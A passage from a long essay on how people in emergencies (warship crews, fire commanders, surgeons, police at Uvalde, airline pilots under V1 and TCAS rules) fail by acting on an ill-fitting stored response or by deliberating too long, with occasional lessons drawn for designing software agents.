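The pauses are a more serious limitation for questions about time pressure, because the officers answered while the scenario stood still, as in the waiting loop. The researchers had also edited the practice scenarios to suit critical thinking, with fewer contacts and more doubt about some contacts' intentions. The experiments suggest that officers can learn to think better once they have stopped to think, but provide no evidence that they learned when to stop.

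Monterey had no untrained group either, so part of the improvement there may have come from having taken the test before.

In the Army test, officers read about the invasion of a fictional island. They rated their agreement with an assessment, read new information and rated their agreement again. The trained officers did not produce significantly more or better arguments, although the report concludes that their arguments were of higher quality. They did make fewer irrelevant points. Neutral statements made up 25% of their total, compared with 39% for the untrained officers.

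The trained officers' ratings were significantly closer to a retired general's than the untrained officers' ratings were on two of the eight problems. On a third, their advantage grew after they had read the new information. If training had no effect and the problems were independent, two or more of the eight comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold about 6% of the time. One of the two successes deserves more weight because the general had chosen that problem beforehand as the most likely to show a benefit. However, the trained and untrained officers came from different bases, and the untrained group had only eight officers.

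### What sets off a re-think

An officer watching an unidentified aircraft knows there is a question to answer, but fire commanders often have to notice a reason to doubt their plan while they are busy carrying it out. In two incidents from Klein and colleagues' 1985 interviews, the commander noticed because something he expected did not happen.

In the first, a captain led his crew into a burning house and had them spray the flames they could see at the back. The water made little difference. The room was strangely quiet and unusually hot, which he could feel because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. At a normal fire, heat comes with noise and water brings the heat down. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor soon collapsed.

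The two accounts of his escape differ. According to the researchers' summary, the floor fell within a minute after the crew had left. In the longer account, the captain was still inside when it fell, and he jumped from a window. He had stayed behind because his crew shouted that a man was missing and he believed it too. In fact, he had sent that man out for a rest without telling the others. He described the incident ten years later, so some details may be unreliable. But if the longer account is right, he recognised the danger in time and nearly died because information about his own crew was missing.

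The captain's decision also shows a weakness in the quick test. The situation was unfamiliar and an error would have been serious, but he could not safely delay. Under the test, he would therefore have acted on his current answer, which was to keep spraying, even though he had begun to doubt it. He needed another stored response that he could use without understanding the problem, and leaving the building was one. An agent will need a similar response for when it has no time to think and good reason to distrust its plan.

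In Judith Orasanu and Ute Fischer's 1997 model of decisions in airline cockpits, a crew first judges what the problem is, how much time there is and how dangerous the situation is. If the danger is high and time is short, the crew acts to protect the aircraft, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause. If there is more time, the crew can gather information and then follow a rule, choose between options or work out a new solution. Crews can sometimes gain time, for example by flying a holding pattern.

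High stakes are a reason to think in the quick test but can be a reason to act in the cockpit model, because the two models deal with different harms. The quick test's second question is about the harm a wrong action would do, while the danger in the cockpit model comes from the situation itself and may grow if the crew does nothing. A designer has to estimate both, since a single "risk" score would not show whether the agent should act quickly or stop to think.

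The second fire was at the factory whose roof felt spongy. Before the commander went up there, he had hoses aimed at what he thought was the source and watched for white smoke. When he had seen none after about 30 seconds, he began to worry that he didn't know where the fire was. It was burning further inside, in a large section of the building that nobody could see from the front.

At another fire, in an apartment building, an acting district chief also became concerned when several minutes passed without white smoke. This time, steel safety doors had blocked his crews on the third floor, and they had gone to get equipment to open the doors before anyone told him. Each man could tell from the missing smoke that his plan was not working, but he still had to find out why.

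Designers can copy one part of this expertise fairly directly, which is to expect a specific sign within a set time. An agent that restores the old software on the payment servers could record in advance that failures should start to fall within two minutes. If they don't, the agent would re-plan, even if nothing else looks wrong. Choosing the sign and the time limit is the hard part, and the commanders had learned to do it from many fires.

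Surgeons must judge when to stop and think during work that goes as expected for long stretches. In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) argue that experts need to work automatically most of the time but must be able to switch to a more effortful state when the operation requires it. The researchers interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five operate in 29 cases totaling 147 hours. The trade publication HealthLeaders Media explains that "slowing down" here means refocusing attention on a problem as it emerges, rather than moving the hands more slowly.

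Surgeons can also fail to make the change, which the researchers call drifting. Often nobody can tell that a surgeon has drifted until an error occurs. One surgeon told them that bile duct injuries "always happen in easy gall bladders", and recalled a case in which the team had been chatting. Easy operations may produce many of these injuries simply because they are more common, even if each one is safer. The quick test still handles seemingly easy cases badly, because a surgeon who believes that a case is routine will answer no to the third question, or never ask it.

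Interviews and observation can't show how many injuries slowing down prevents. A later project by the Moulton Lab made it easier to study the moments when surgeons slow down. Ten surgeons, who had each done more than 250 keyhole gall bladder removals, watched edited videos of the operation and said what they were thinking, and the researchers looked for the points at which they slowed down. Every surgeon saw the same operations, so the researchers could compare whether experts become wary at the same moments. But the surgeons knew they were there to watch closely, and nobody was chatting to them.

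## Recognising the two ways the choice goes wrong

A surgeon who drifts carries on with a routine after the operation has stopped being routine. People can also keep waiting or thinking after the time to act has passed. The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made these opposite mistakes less than 14 months apart, during the Iran-Iraq War. The crew of the USS Stark did not defend the ship against an attacker, and 37 of them died. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

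### The USS Stark waits

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter flew south over the Gulf, where Iraq had been attacking Iranian shipping. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's official investigation report includes a minute-by-minute timeline (U.S. Navy, 2018). About an hour before the attack, the captain visited the combat information centre, where the crew tracked other craft and controlled the weapons. He told the officer in charge to watch the fighter closely because Iraqi pilots had recently been coming further south. He was in his cabin when the missiles arrived.

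The officer and his team assumed the fighter would fly past. They prepared to record details for a report that ships had to file after warning an aircraft. At about 9.03 p.m., with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked for permission to send the standard radio warning. The officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. At about 9.07 the pilot fired his first missile. The officer saw the turn on radar at about the same time and ordered the warning, which went out a minute later. Two missiles hit the Stark at about 9.09, and it never fired a weapon.

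The officer was waiting, and he had not settled on a distance or a change of course that would end the wait. Nothing in the timeline suggests that he was weighing a difficult decision. The senior naval officers whom Cohen and his co-authors interviewed also waited, but they got their weapons ready first and chose a tripwire. On the Stark, the weapons control officer's post was empty, and the technician who operated the ship's last-ditch gun had gone to the toilet. By the time the officer saw the turn, his crew no longer had the minutes they needed to prepare.

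Warning the pilot earlier would have had almost no downside, although it might not have stopped him. Standing orders required ships to ask potentially hostile aircraft to identify themselves, and to do more if they got no answer. The officer who briefed the ship on its rules of engagement had also warned that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* treats Sharp's account as more authoritative than Congress's parallel account, because he cross-examined everyone involved while the congressional team interviewed only enlisted sailors.

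### The USS Vincennes fires

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they could respond before being shot at. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian territorial waters at the time. The airliner's normal route took it towards the ship.

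In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the next seven minutes. About three minutes after takeoff, a sailor picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor had selected the airliner on his screen, but his receiver was still picking up signals from near the airport after the airliner had left. The ship's main computer never recorded that code from the airliner.

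As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, another sailor began reporting that it was descending. He repeated the reports whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The tapes show the airliner climbing the whole time. Navy doctors who advised Fogarty suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The captain's adviser on air threats passed on the reports without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. Another officer had jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat.

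The captain had announced that he would engage at 20 miles, but then held off because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. Waiting gave him more time, as it had the senior officers in the interviews, but nobody used that time to check the identification against the ship's own data.

The crew's other checks could not distinguish an airliner from an attacker. They radioed repeated warnings and aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft. In the incident with the slow aircraft near an American cruiser, aiming such a radar had prompted a friendly pilot to switch on his transponder, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect it. Fogarty also thought the airline pilots were probably too busy after takeoff to listen to the distress frequency. Several of the warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The crew could therefore have expected silence from an airliner as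 well as from an attacker, but they counted it as a sign of attack. Recent experience probably encouraged them to do so. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were commercial.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the false reports of descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. He thought the captain would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

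The captain of another American ship, the USS Sides, watched the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft's course did not bring it close to his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

Whether the Vincennes made a logic error depends on whether we treat the captain or the whole ship as the agent. Fogarty judged that the captain acted prudently on the information he received, but the ship as a whole had the right altitude and acted on the wrong one. Anyone assessing an AI agent will face the same difficulty when one component has a correct reading but passes a wrong summary to the component that acts.

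Both crews formed an early idea of what the aircraft was doing and failed to revise it. This led to opposite errors, because the Stark's crew believed they didn't need to act and the Vincennes's crew believed they needed to fire missiles.

Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for the captain's decision to fire. No one can measure how much it influenced the captain, but he had reason to remember it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, the Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer, and both were to leave the service. After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist gave the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. A commander who compared the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that waiting too long was more dangerous to his career than firing too soon.

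### When the checklist does not fit

Airline crews rely on stored responses more openly than naval officers do, because much of what they should do in an emergency is printed on a checklist. In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) reviewed 107 reports that pilots sent to an American safety database between January 1999 and July 2000. They called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single fault, pilots often practised it in a simulator and they had a good checklist for it. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) later published the full counts in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*.

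| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| Total | 25 | 82 | 107 |

By these counts, 86% of textbook emergencies went well, compared with 7% of the others. The 2003 paper describes some problem in all 85 non-textbook emergencies, which conflicts with the six successes in the later table.

The percentages are weak evidence about flying in general, because pilots file these reports voluntarily, usually when something has gone badly, and nobody verifies them. The large gap between the two types is also partly due to how the cases were classified, since a well-written checklist counted both towards calling an emergency "textbook" and towards judging that it had gone well. Not all of the 79 bad cases involve mistakes by pilots, because the fault could lie with air traffic control or the checklist. The reports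 are therefore more useful for learning how prepared responses fail than for estimating how often they fail.

Sometimes no checklist existed, as when a crew could not retract the landing gear. In other cases one existed for the right fault but the wrong circumstances. A crew that lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing used a checklist written for flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another checklist told pilots who smelled smoke to turn off two fans. This is harmless in the air, but on the ground one of those fans is the main source of cooling for the electronics. Another crew looked up a warning before takeoff and read that it was a maintenance matter that would not affect the flight. After takeoff they found a second document that said they should have had the fault repaired before leaving.

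Pilots could also go wrong even when they had a suitable checklist. One pilot whose landing gear would not extend completed the procedure for it six times in a row. Repeating a procedure once may be sensible, since the first attempt could have failed by chance, but many pilots had no guidance on when to stop. Other crews finished a checklist and then behaved as if "this flight is normal again". One crew lost a hydraulic system at cruising altitude, completed the procedure and continued to their destination. Burian and Barshi thought that pilots in such cases paid too little attention to how the fault would affect the rest of the flight, including how well the brakes would work on landing.

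Unreliable triggers also weaken a stored response. Burian and colleagues cite a count of cargo smoke alarms from 1994 to 1999 in which false alarms outnumbered real ones 200 to 1. A crew that diverts at every alarm will make many needless emergency landings, some at unfamiliar airports, but one that has learned to ignore the alarm may carry a real fire across an ocean. Better judgment in the cockpit can help only a little, because the crew often has no other way to check the hold.

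Automatic systems can also apply a response in the wrong situation. In 1991, an airliner leaving Stockholm sucked ice into its engines during takeoff, and they began to surge. An automatic system then increased the power without alerting the pilots, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew that the system existed, so the crew could not override it, which made it a precommitted policy in the strict sense.

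Training may hide these problems. Burian and colleagues report that crews in simulators rarely face an emergency with no checklist, or one in which the checklist doesn't work. Pilots therefore get much more practice at carrying out responses than at noticing that one has failed. Stress adds to the difficulty by narrowing attention and reducing working memory. Well-practised physical skills hold up much better, so a frightened pilot may competently perform the wrong procedure.

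### Pilots who carry on

A flight plan is a stored response too, and pilots sometimes continue with it after conditions have changed. Researchers call this plan continuation. Some pilots in Burian and Barshi's reports called it "get-there-itis" and admitted that they had flown on to their destinations when diverting would have been safer. Pressure from employers, real or imagined, contributed. One pilot wrote that fear of punishment for a delay might have made him reluctant to shut down a burning engine.

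These accounts suggest that pilots see the danger and accept it because they want to arrive. In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience* (2002), Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare tested a competing explanation, that pilots misjudge the weather. Pilots flew a simulated cross-country trip on which the weather deteriorated early for some and later for others. Those who met bad weather early flew further into it and judged the weather to be better than the others did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots pressed on because of the time they had already invested. Pilots with more flying experience turned back sooner.

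This suggests that many pilots continue because they misjudge the conditions, though pilots in a simulator don't risk a real crash or an angry employer. A pilot under pressure needs permission to divert, while one who has misread the weather needs a limit set in advance, such as a minimum visibility, that doesn't depend on how the weather looks at the time. The second remedy is probably more useful for an AI agent, which may have no employer to fear but can easily mistake a changed situation for the one it planned for.

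### When thinking goes on too long

Emergency commanders can also make the opposite mistake, thinking about a decision until it no longer matters. Psychologists who study this call it decision inertia. *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents*, which defines the term, describes people who loop between assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them, although no more useful information is coming. The looping becomes redundant when it lasts until they have lost the chance to act.

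Commanders experiencing decision inertia think intensely about the decision, unlike people who avoid a decision by putting it out of their minds. They do this because they know how bad the consequences of failing to decide could be, so telling them that the matter is urgent may make them deliberate harder.

*Decision inertia* (Alison, Power and colleagues, 2015) examines a two-day simulated disaster involving 194 people from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services. The researchers analysed who communicated with whom and about what, and five experts later identified the critical turning points. Inertia appeared when a decision had no time limit, involved several agencies and lacked an overarching goal. Under those conditions, the agencies talked less to each other and sought information they did not need.

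The missing time limit is the most surprising of these conditions, because one might expect deadlines to make decisions worse. But a commander with no deadline never reaches a moment when more thinking is plainly too late, and the harm from delay builds up gradually, as it does with the failing payments in the software example. The exercise could not isolate this effect, because the researchers did not compare teams making the same decision with and without a deadline.

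In *Redundant Deliberation About Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison (2017) interviewed 31 British emergency commanders (12 police, 15 fire and 4 ambulance) using the Critical Decision Method, a step-by-step interview like the one Klein's team had used. The commanders described being torn between acting to save lives and holding back to avoid further harm, for example to their own crews. The joint guidance for British emergency services includes both aims. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that these aims conflict psychologically because one directs attention to what a commander could achieve and the other to what could go wrong.

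Nearly half of these commanders were fire officers, yet the fire officers Klein studied hardly ever compared options. The incidents may explain the difference. Klein's officers mostly recognised their fires and could find an action that seemed workable. A commander who expects every option to end badly has no workable action to accept, so the usual process never finishes.

Neither study shows how often inertia occurs or how much harm it does. The interviews depend on memory, and the exercise put nobody in danger. The definition also relies partly on hindsight. An observer can say afterwards that no useful information was coming, but a commander waiting for a report from inside a building often cannot know that.

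Some disasters combine inertia with a stored response that no longer fits. When fire broke out in London's Grenfell Tower in 2017, the fire service told residents to stay in their flats, which is the standard advice for buildings designed to confine a fire to one flat. The flames spread up the outside of the building, and 72 people died. The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) argues that the fire service took too long to recognise that the fire was out of control and to tell people to leave. The stay-put advice was a reasonable stored response at the start, but it remained the default while commanders were still deciding what to do.

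### Seventy-seven minutes in Uvalde

On 24 May 2022, a gunman entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, and began shooting in two connected classrooms. Since the 1999 Columbine school shooting, American police have trained to go straight towards an active shooter and to put stopping him ahead of their own safety. This doctrine is close to a precommitted policy. Police adopted it because earlier officers had waited outside for specialist teams while victims died.

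The US Justice Department judged the police response against that doctrine in its *Critical Incident Review* (2024). The first officers entered the building within about three minutes of the gunman, and some of them moved straight towards the classrooms. The gunman fired, fragments hit two of them, and they fell back. Police entered the classrooms and killed him 77 minutes after the first officers arrived. Nineteen children and two teachers died.

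The officers spent much of that time evacuating other classrooms, calling for more equipment and searching for keys to a door that the review team thought was probably unlocked. More than half an hour after the police arrived, word spread that a child had phoned from one of the classrooms. About ten minutes later the gunman fired four more shots. Officers moved closer to the doors, but nobody went in for nearly another half hour.

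The officers in charge hesitated, but they had also switched to a different stored response. They treated the gunman as a barricaded subject, a man shut in a room who was no longer attacking anyone. Police learn to handle that situation by slowing down, containing the person and negotiating. The reviewers' central criticism was that the officers should have recognised an active attack immediately and kept pushing towards the gunman. Waiting can be a trained response, and people can apply it to the wrong case as easily as any other.

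Uvalde also shows the risk of leaving people free to set rules aside. Fire commanders used that freedom to depart from a standard procedure and get a trapped driver out more quickly, but the officers in Uvalde used it to abandon a good rule once it became frightening to follow. A stricter rule might have helped them, but only if they agreed that its trigger had occurred. Someone who believes an attack is over will not act on an instruction to enter at once during an active attack.

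### Why neither obvious remedy is enough

After a disaster, investigators often recommend either that people follow the rules or that they use their judgment. In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker explained why neither recommendation works alone. People may stick to a procedure when the situation calls for something else, and critics then blame them for being inflexible. Or they may adapt the procedure without fully understanding the situation, and critics blame them for departing from the rules if the adaptation fails.

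Dekker discusses Swissair Flight 111, which caught fire over the Atlantic in 1998. The pilots smelled smoke but, as Burian and colleagues note, could not tell at first whether it came from a fire or from the air conditioning. The first officer suggested steps towards a quicker landing, while the captain worked through the checklist. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the pilots noticed the smell, killing all 229 people on board.

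The outcome doesn't show whether the captain was wrong to keep following the checklist. Canadian investigators calculated that the crew could not have reached the nearest suitable airport in time even if they had headed there as soon as they smelled smoke. And if the smell had come from the air conditioning, as such smells often do, a rushed landing in a heavy aircraft would have been a needless risk.

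An organisation can correct one failure without watching for the other, as the Navy did after the attack on the Stark. Its revised rules made it clearer that commanders could shoot first, which was a reasonable response to a ship that had never fired but did nothing to help a crew tell an airliner from a fighter. An instruction to use judgment would not have saved Flight 655 either, because the captain did use his judgment but had false information.

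Dekker recommends that organisations study the gap between their procedures and what people actually do, and help people become skilled at judging when and how to adapt. This is sensible for airlines, whose pilots build up experience over decades. It gives less guidance on what someone should do in the next 30 seconds, or on how to build the skill into a software agent that starts each task without memory of the last one. Some organisations avoid the problem in particular emergencies by removing the choice, as airlines do with their rules for rejecting a takeoff and avoiding a collision.

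### Signs of each failure

Even before the outcome is known, an observer can look for signs of trouble. When a stored response does not fit, the expected result often fails to appear, and the person repeats the response anyway. The pilot who ran the landing-gear procedure six times is the clearest example. A software agent would be doing the same if it restored the old version on the payment servers, saw no fall in failures and restored it again.

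Another sign is how people handle contrary information. When someone on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, the only response was a raised hand. Reports that it was descending grew louder, but nobody checked the altitude display. An observer should be suspicious when confidence rises but nobody has gone back to the original data. The observer can ask what the person would expect to see if the current belief were wrong. The Vincennes crew could have answered that an airliner would be climbing, and then seen from a glance at a console that this one was.

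People who have deliberated too long return to the same options without any new information. They may ask for information that would not change what they do, or turn to useful but secondary tasks, as the officers in Uvalde did when they looked for keys. An observer can ask what they are waiting for and what they will do when it arrives. The officer on the Stark would have struggled to answer. An agent that reads the same server logs for a third time while payments fail may be in a similar position, and an observer could see the repetition in its record of actions.

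These signs can mislead. They come mostly from cases that ended badly, and nobody has counted how often they also appear when things go well. A crew may repeat a procedure and succeed on the second attempt. A long silence in a command post may mean the commander has a firm plan and is waiting for its trigger. So if there is time, asking the person is usually better than judging from behaviour alone.

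Both sets of signs sometimes appear at once, as at Grenfell, where the old advice continued while commanders were slow to change it. The most urgent thing to examine then is the default action. If it is doing harm, someone needs to stop it before the deliberation ends, even if nobody has decided what should replace it.

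## Fixing responses before the emergency

In a few emergencies, airlines don't let the crew choose the response. Engineers and regulators choose it beforehand, and the pilots agree to carry it out when they see a particular speed, warning or measurement. Researchers have counted how often crews comply, so these rules provide unusually good evidence about when a response should be binding.

### The takeoff decision speed

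A crew may abandon a takeoff because of an engine failure, a burst tyre or another aircraft on the runway. They can stop easily at low speed, but at high speed they may run off the end of the runway. Every takeoff therefore has a decision speed, V1, which the crew knows before the takeoff begins. One pilot, or an automatic voice, calls out "V1" as the aircraft passes that speed. If the crew has not begun to stop by then, they should take off and deal with the problem in the air, unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

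V1 can't be higher than the maximum speed from which the aircraft can stop within the distance given in its flight manual, or lower than the minimum speed from which it can still take off safely after losing an engine. Van Es explains both limits in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (2010), a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR.

A simplified version of the stopping calculation shows how much a short delay matters. Suppose the aircraft speeds up at a steady rate a until it reaches speed v, travels at that speed for a reaction time t, and then slows at a steady rate b. The length of runway it uses is

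v²/2a + vt + v²/2b

On a 2,000-metre runway, an aircraft that accelerates at a = 2 metres per second squared and brakes at b = 3 metres per second squared, with a reaction time of two seconds, can stop from a speed of at most about 130 knots. If it accelerates for three more seconds before the reaction time begins, it will still be doing about 90 knots at the end of the runway.

Three seconds is not long to work out what a loud bang was, and pilots get little practice at it. Crews abandon about one takeoff in 1,800, so a long-haul pilot can expect to do it roughly once in 25 years. Almost 90% of these stops happen below 100 knots, so no pilot has learned from hundreds of high-speed stops the way fire commanders learn from hundreds of fires.

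The rules therefore narrow the choice as the aircraft speeds up. Below about 80 or 100 knots, depending on the airline, the crew stops for any fault. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects how the aircraft handles. Most modern aircraft also suppress some system warnings from about 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet, which gives the crew fewer minor faults to misread.

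Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them the aircraft did not stop on the runway. That figure doesn't measure how often late stops fail overall, because those that end safely may never enter an accident database.

In the cases from 1994 onwards, van Es judged that 44% of the crews should have continued and 32% were right to stop, with the rest unclear. The share of wrong decisions had been 51% before an industry group led by Boeing issued training material on the subject in 1993. The accident rate also fell by about a quarter, but more reliable engines and better tyres could account for that.

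Crews find some faults much harder to judge than others. For an engine failure, they compare a few instrument readings and check whether they have passed V1. They have nothing so definite to go on when the aircraft vibrates violently. During one takeoff from Frankfurt, a captain heard a bang, felt severe shaking and concluded that the aircraft was not safe to fly. He managed to stop on the runway. A tyre had burst. Under the rule, he had to judge for himself whether the aircraft could fly, but he said later that he had never felt vibration like it in an aircraft.

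Yet an absolute rule against stopping a takeoff above V1 would sometimes kill people. OPSGROUP, which publishes safety information for pilots, cites the crew of an MD-83 airliner who rightly stopped above V1 in 2017 because the elevator had jammed and the nose would not rise. A Flight Safety Foundation article describes a less clear case, in which a first officer stopped a Boeing 737 after V1 because he believed it was unsafe to fly. The Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor endorsed his decision.

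In 11% of van Es's later cases, crews decided before V1 to stop but did not begin stopping until after it. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study, 17% of pilots took more than four seconds to act after a colleague called out an engine failure. If a limit is set without allowing for reaction time, people can therefore cross it while they are still trying to obey it.

Rehearsal can also produce the wrong movement. At Gatwick in June 2024, a first officer heard the automatic "V1" call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving that hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, and its brakes caught fire. According to Masson, in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*, the first officer was experienced on the type and could not explain what he had done.

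### Why both crews must obey

Unlike a crew at V1, two crews on a collision course each need to know what the other will do, because if both climb or both descend, they may still collide.

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to prevent this. It first announces nearby traffic so that the pilots can look for it. If a collision seems likely, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how it chooses the instruction. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates how close the aircraft will come. It then simulates a climb and a descent, each starting five seconds later to allow for the pilot's reaction, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. Within that direction, it chooses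 the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough distance.

When both aircraft have TCAS, one unit chooses a manoeuvre first and sends the other "do not climb" or "do not descend". The second must then choose a compatible one. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller was handling the whole area alone on two screens. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone system and a visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what followed in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

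| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the pilot complies about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is starting to descend |
| 33 | | One pilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor says the controller is guiding them down |
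| 29 | | Controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller misses it | |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two of them died.

The Tupolev's crew made a reasonable choice in following the controller's instruction to descend. The BFU concluded that this instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The descent became fatal because the Boeing's crew was following TCAS, which relied on the Tupolev climbing.

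The Tupolev's crew had not plainly broken a rule. Under international procedures, pilots were to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. The aircraft's operations manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The crew therefore had two stored responses with opposite effects and no clear order of priority. The BFU argued that pilots should simply follow the TCAS advisory, because they have no better basis for a decision.

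That argument depends on TCAS being right, but at Überlingen TCAS made a mistake too, by continuing to instruct the Boeing's crew to descend while the Tupolev was also descending. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, who designed its successor, note in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that the crash would not have happened if TCAS had detected this and instructed the Boeing to climb. Engineers later changed the logic to handle this situation. When a rule binds people to follow a machine's orders, it matters more that those orders are correct.

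The duty is now much clearer. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, says that pilots must follow every advisory immediately, even when it contradicts air traffic control. American crews, however, may decline an advisory if they believe it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep safely clear of it.

Crews often don't comply, though. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar recordings covering nine million flight hours over Europe and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58%, the crew either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Crews did better 12 seconds after the advisory, but were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), puts the share who manoeuvred the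 opposite way at 34%. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" instructions never rose above 30%.

These figures may overstate the danger. Radar doesn't record what pilots could see, and the study could not establish directly whether the incorrect responses made flying less safe. Crews also have good reason to doubt the warnings. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that, in some situations, more than 80% of advisories came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. In American data, about half of all advisories concerned aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart in clear weather. Pilots who learn that most advisories are needless may hesitate when one is necessary.

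An airline can rely less on pilots obeying advisories if the response is built into the aircraft. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and the pilots' guidance display to help crews fly the advisory correctly. This makes the rule more like a commitment, but it doesn't make the advisories more accurate.

### A table of answers

Engineers wrote TCAS as a long list of if-then rules and found it hard to change one without disrupting others. ACAS X, its planned successor, replaces the list with a table of numbers. A computer works out the best response to millions of possible situations before takeoff, and the equipment on board looks up the answer.

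For vertical manoeuvres, five quantities describe the situation: the difference in altitude between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory already in force, and the time until the two are horizontally close. The designers set a large penalty for a near-collision and small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also estimate how the aircraft are likely to move and how long the pilot might take to respond.

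The computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision, a method known as dynamic programming. It calculates the expected cost Q of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the minimum corresponds to the lowest-cost action a′ available in s′. The sum is over all situations that could come next.

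As an invented example, suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000, an advisory has a penalty of 10, and the aircraft are at the same height one step before they meet. If doing nothing leads to a collision 60% of the time, its expected penalty is 600. If an advisory to climb cuts that chance to 10%, its expected penalty is 10 plus 100, or 110. The computer records both, marks the climb as better, and uses 110 as the penalty for reaching this situation when it calculates the step before.

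A realistic table may need to cover 10 million situations. The possible paths through them outnumber the particles in the universe, but the method never lists the paths. In 2012, an ordinary desktop computer could finish the table in about 10 minutes, and it took up about 300 megabytes. Once a second in flight, the equipment estimates where the aircraft might be, averages the table's penalties for each action according to how likely each position is, and selects the action with the lowest average.

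Sometimes the best action is to wait. If an intruder is at nearly the same height and still some way off, it may be unclear which aircraft will end up higher. An early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way and need reversing, so the equipment follows the table and delays it. This differs from the open-ended wait on the Stark because the designers worked out in advance when waiting is better than acting, and the equipment checks every second whether it still is.

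In simulations, an early version reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were landing side by side on parallel runways. The designers had not explicitly modelled these approaches, which pilots fly every day, so the computer had found the best responses for a model that left them out.

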